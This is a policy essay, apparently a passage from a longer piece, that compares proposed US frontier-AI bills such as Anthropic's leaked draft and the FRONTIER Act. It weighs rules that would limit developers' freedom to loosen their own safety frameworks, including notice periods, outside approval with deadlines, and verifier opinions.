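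Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would give the government less power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to it or to the evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the risk would have to be imminent and involve harm on the same scale as in SB 53.

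Press accounts of Anthropic's draft describe no rule on revising a framework. Without a regulator that can set standards, a revised framework would also have no legal minimum to meet. Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Hashim considered the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

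A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a government testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Kestrel's developer could still rewrite its framework, but doing so wouldn't change the government's tests. The government would need enough expert staff to test every frontier model without holding up the safe ones.

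LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that other senators were working on a different bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI, which has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, backs the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would still leave OpenAI largely free to revise its framework, since developers would decide when to make revisions.

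### The case for free revision

Developers have good reasons to want to change their frameworks quickly. Many early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic later relaxed its first threshold for self-replication, which it had chosen partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. If an outside body had refused the change, Anthropic might have spent money and staff time guarding against the wrong danger.

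Rules about testing can also backfire. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it considered even approval by its own board impractical, and an outside body that met once a quarter would have been slower.

Requiring approval can also delay improvements. In 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to make the Critical cyber threshold easier to reach. If that change had needed permission, a cautious agency might have spent months on it. The British offshore rule covers material changes whether they make an installation safer or more dangerous.

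Developers may also promise less if they cannot take a promise back. Suppose Kestrel's developer is considering the 12-week rule years in advance and thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule will turn out to be pointless. If it can delete a pointless rule, the mistake costs little. If it is stuck with the rule, the expected cost of that mistake is

0.3 × $240 million = $72 million

A developer might then prefer to write "appropriate safeguards" and promise no delay. Frameworks that promise less could also lead to weaker laws, because lawmakers borrow from what developers already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

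An official who can refuse a revision could also use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That concern is a fair reason to want written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, though it doesn't justify the draft's weakness.

Even the US nuclear regulator has loosened its rules somewhat. NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* says the agency rewrote rule 50.59 partly to give operators "some limited flexibility" to make changes without prior approval. The agency still required permission where a change could matter to safety.

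These arguments are strongest against a rule that treats every edit alike, and much weaker against a rule that covers only the few terms that would delay a model's release. A developer that finds a mistake in a threshold can usually explain it to an outsider, and the explanation should not depend on which model is due out next week. A promise that a company drops as soon as it becomes difficult to keep also offers less protection than it appears to, so the public may lose little if companies stop making such promises.

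### Choosing among the designs

A legal minimum would be most useful where developers already agree on what to do. All three companies have safeguards against help with known biological weapons, so a law could require the safeguards they share. If the minimum covered five of Kestrel's 12 weeks of work, the developer could delete the rest of its promise but would still have to wait five weeks. A minimum would be less useful for automated AI research. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its own threshold for that research, and in its June proposals for federal law it called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" (Anthropic, 2026). A legislature that set a numerical threshold today would probably choose a bad one.

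Requiring advance notice is the easiest rule to add because nobody has to decide whether the revision is wise. Anthropic weakened its insider security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. If it had needed to give 60 days' notice, the weaker standard would have applied from 13 July. Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter standard until then, delay the model by up to 52 days, or break its policy. Its staff and critics could have used that time to ask why the standard no longer covered engineers with access to the weights. But notice would not have helped if the company had ignored their objections.

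Requiring an outside body's approval offers more protection, and requiring it only for changes that loosen a framework would answer much of the case for letting developers revise freely. Of the eighteen main changes that Anthropic made to its policy between October 2024 and July 2026, eight loosened it, three tightened it and seven did neither. The eight came in five revisions, so the outside body would have had five cases from Anthropic in about 21 months. A small expert staff could handle cases at that rate from several developers.

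Someone would still have to decide what counts as loosening, and many revisions loosen some rules while tightening others. A simple test is whether the new text would let through any model that the old text would have stopped. If so, the developer would need approval for that part, while the rest could take effect immediately. Developers could apply the test themselves and publish their reasoning, as nuclear operators must record theirs, with a penalty for misapplying it in bad faith. A developer could then no longer avoid a penalty just by changing the text first.

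The approving body would need a deadline, and the law would have to specify what happens if the body misses it. If silence counts as consent after 30 days, an overworked agency can delay Kestrel by only 30 days. If silence counts as refusal, as it does for British offshore safety cases, the promise stays in force for the full 12 weeks, even if it was a mistake. Treating silence as refusal suits terms that halt development or release, where a wrong approval could do the most damage. Treating it as consent is enough for changes to how a company tests its models.

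Outside audits would help most if they came before a loosening took effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would already have access to the developer's unredacted records and a duty to judge its framework. Congress could add a sentence requiring the verifier to give an opinion on any loosening before the developer applied it to a model. The opinion could be advisory, but a developer that ignored an unfavourable one would have to release Kestrel after an independent expert had called the new rule inadequate, so loosening the framework would do more harm to its reputation. The verifier would need some protection, since the developer chooses it and could replace it with a more agreeable one. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules would help, and so would the threat that a verifier could lose its licence for approving models that turn out to be too dangerous.
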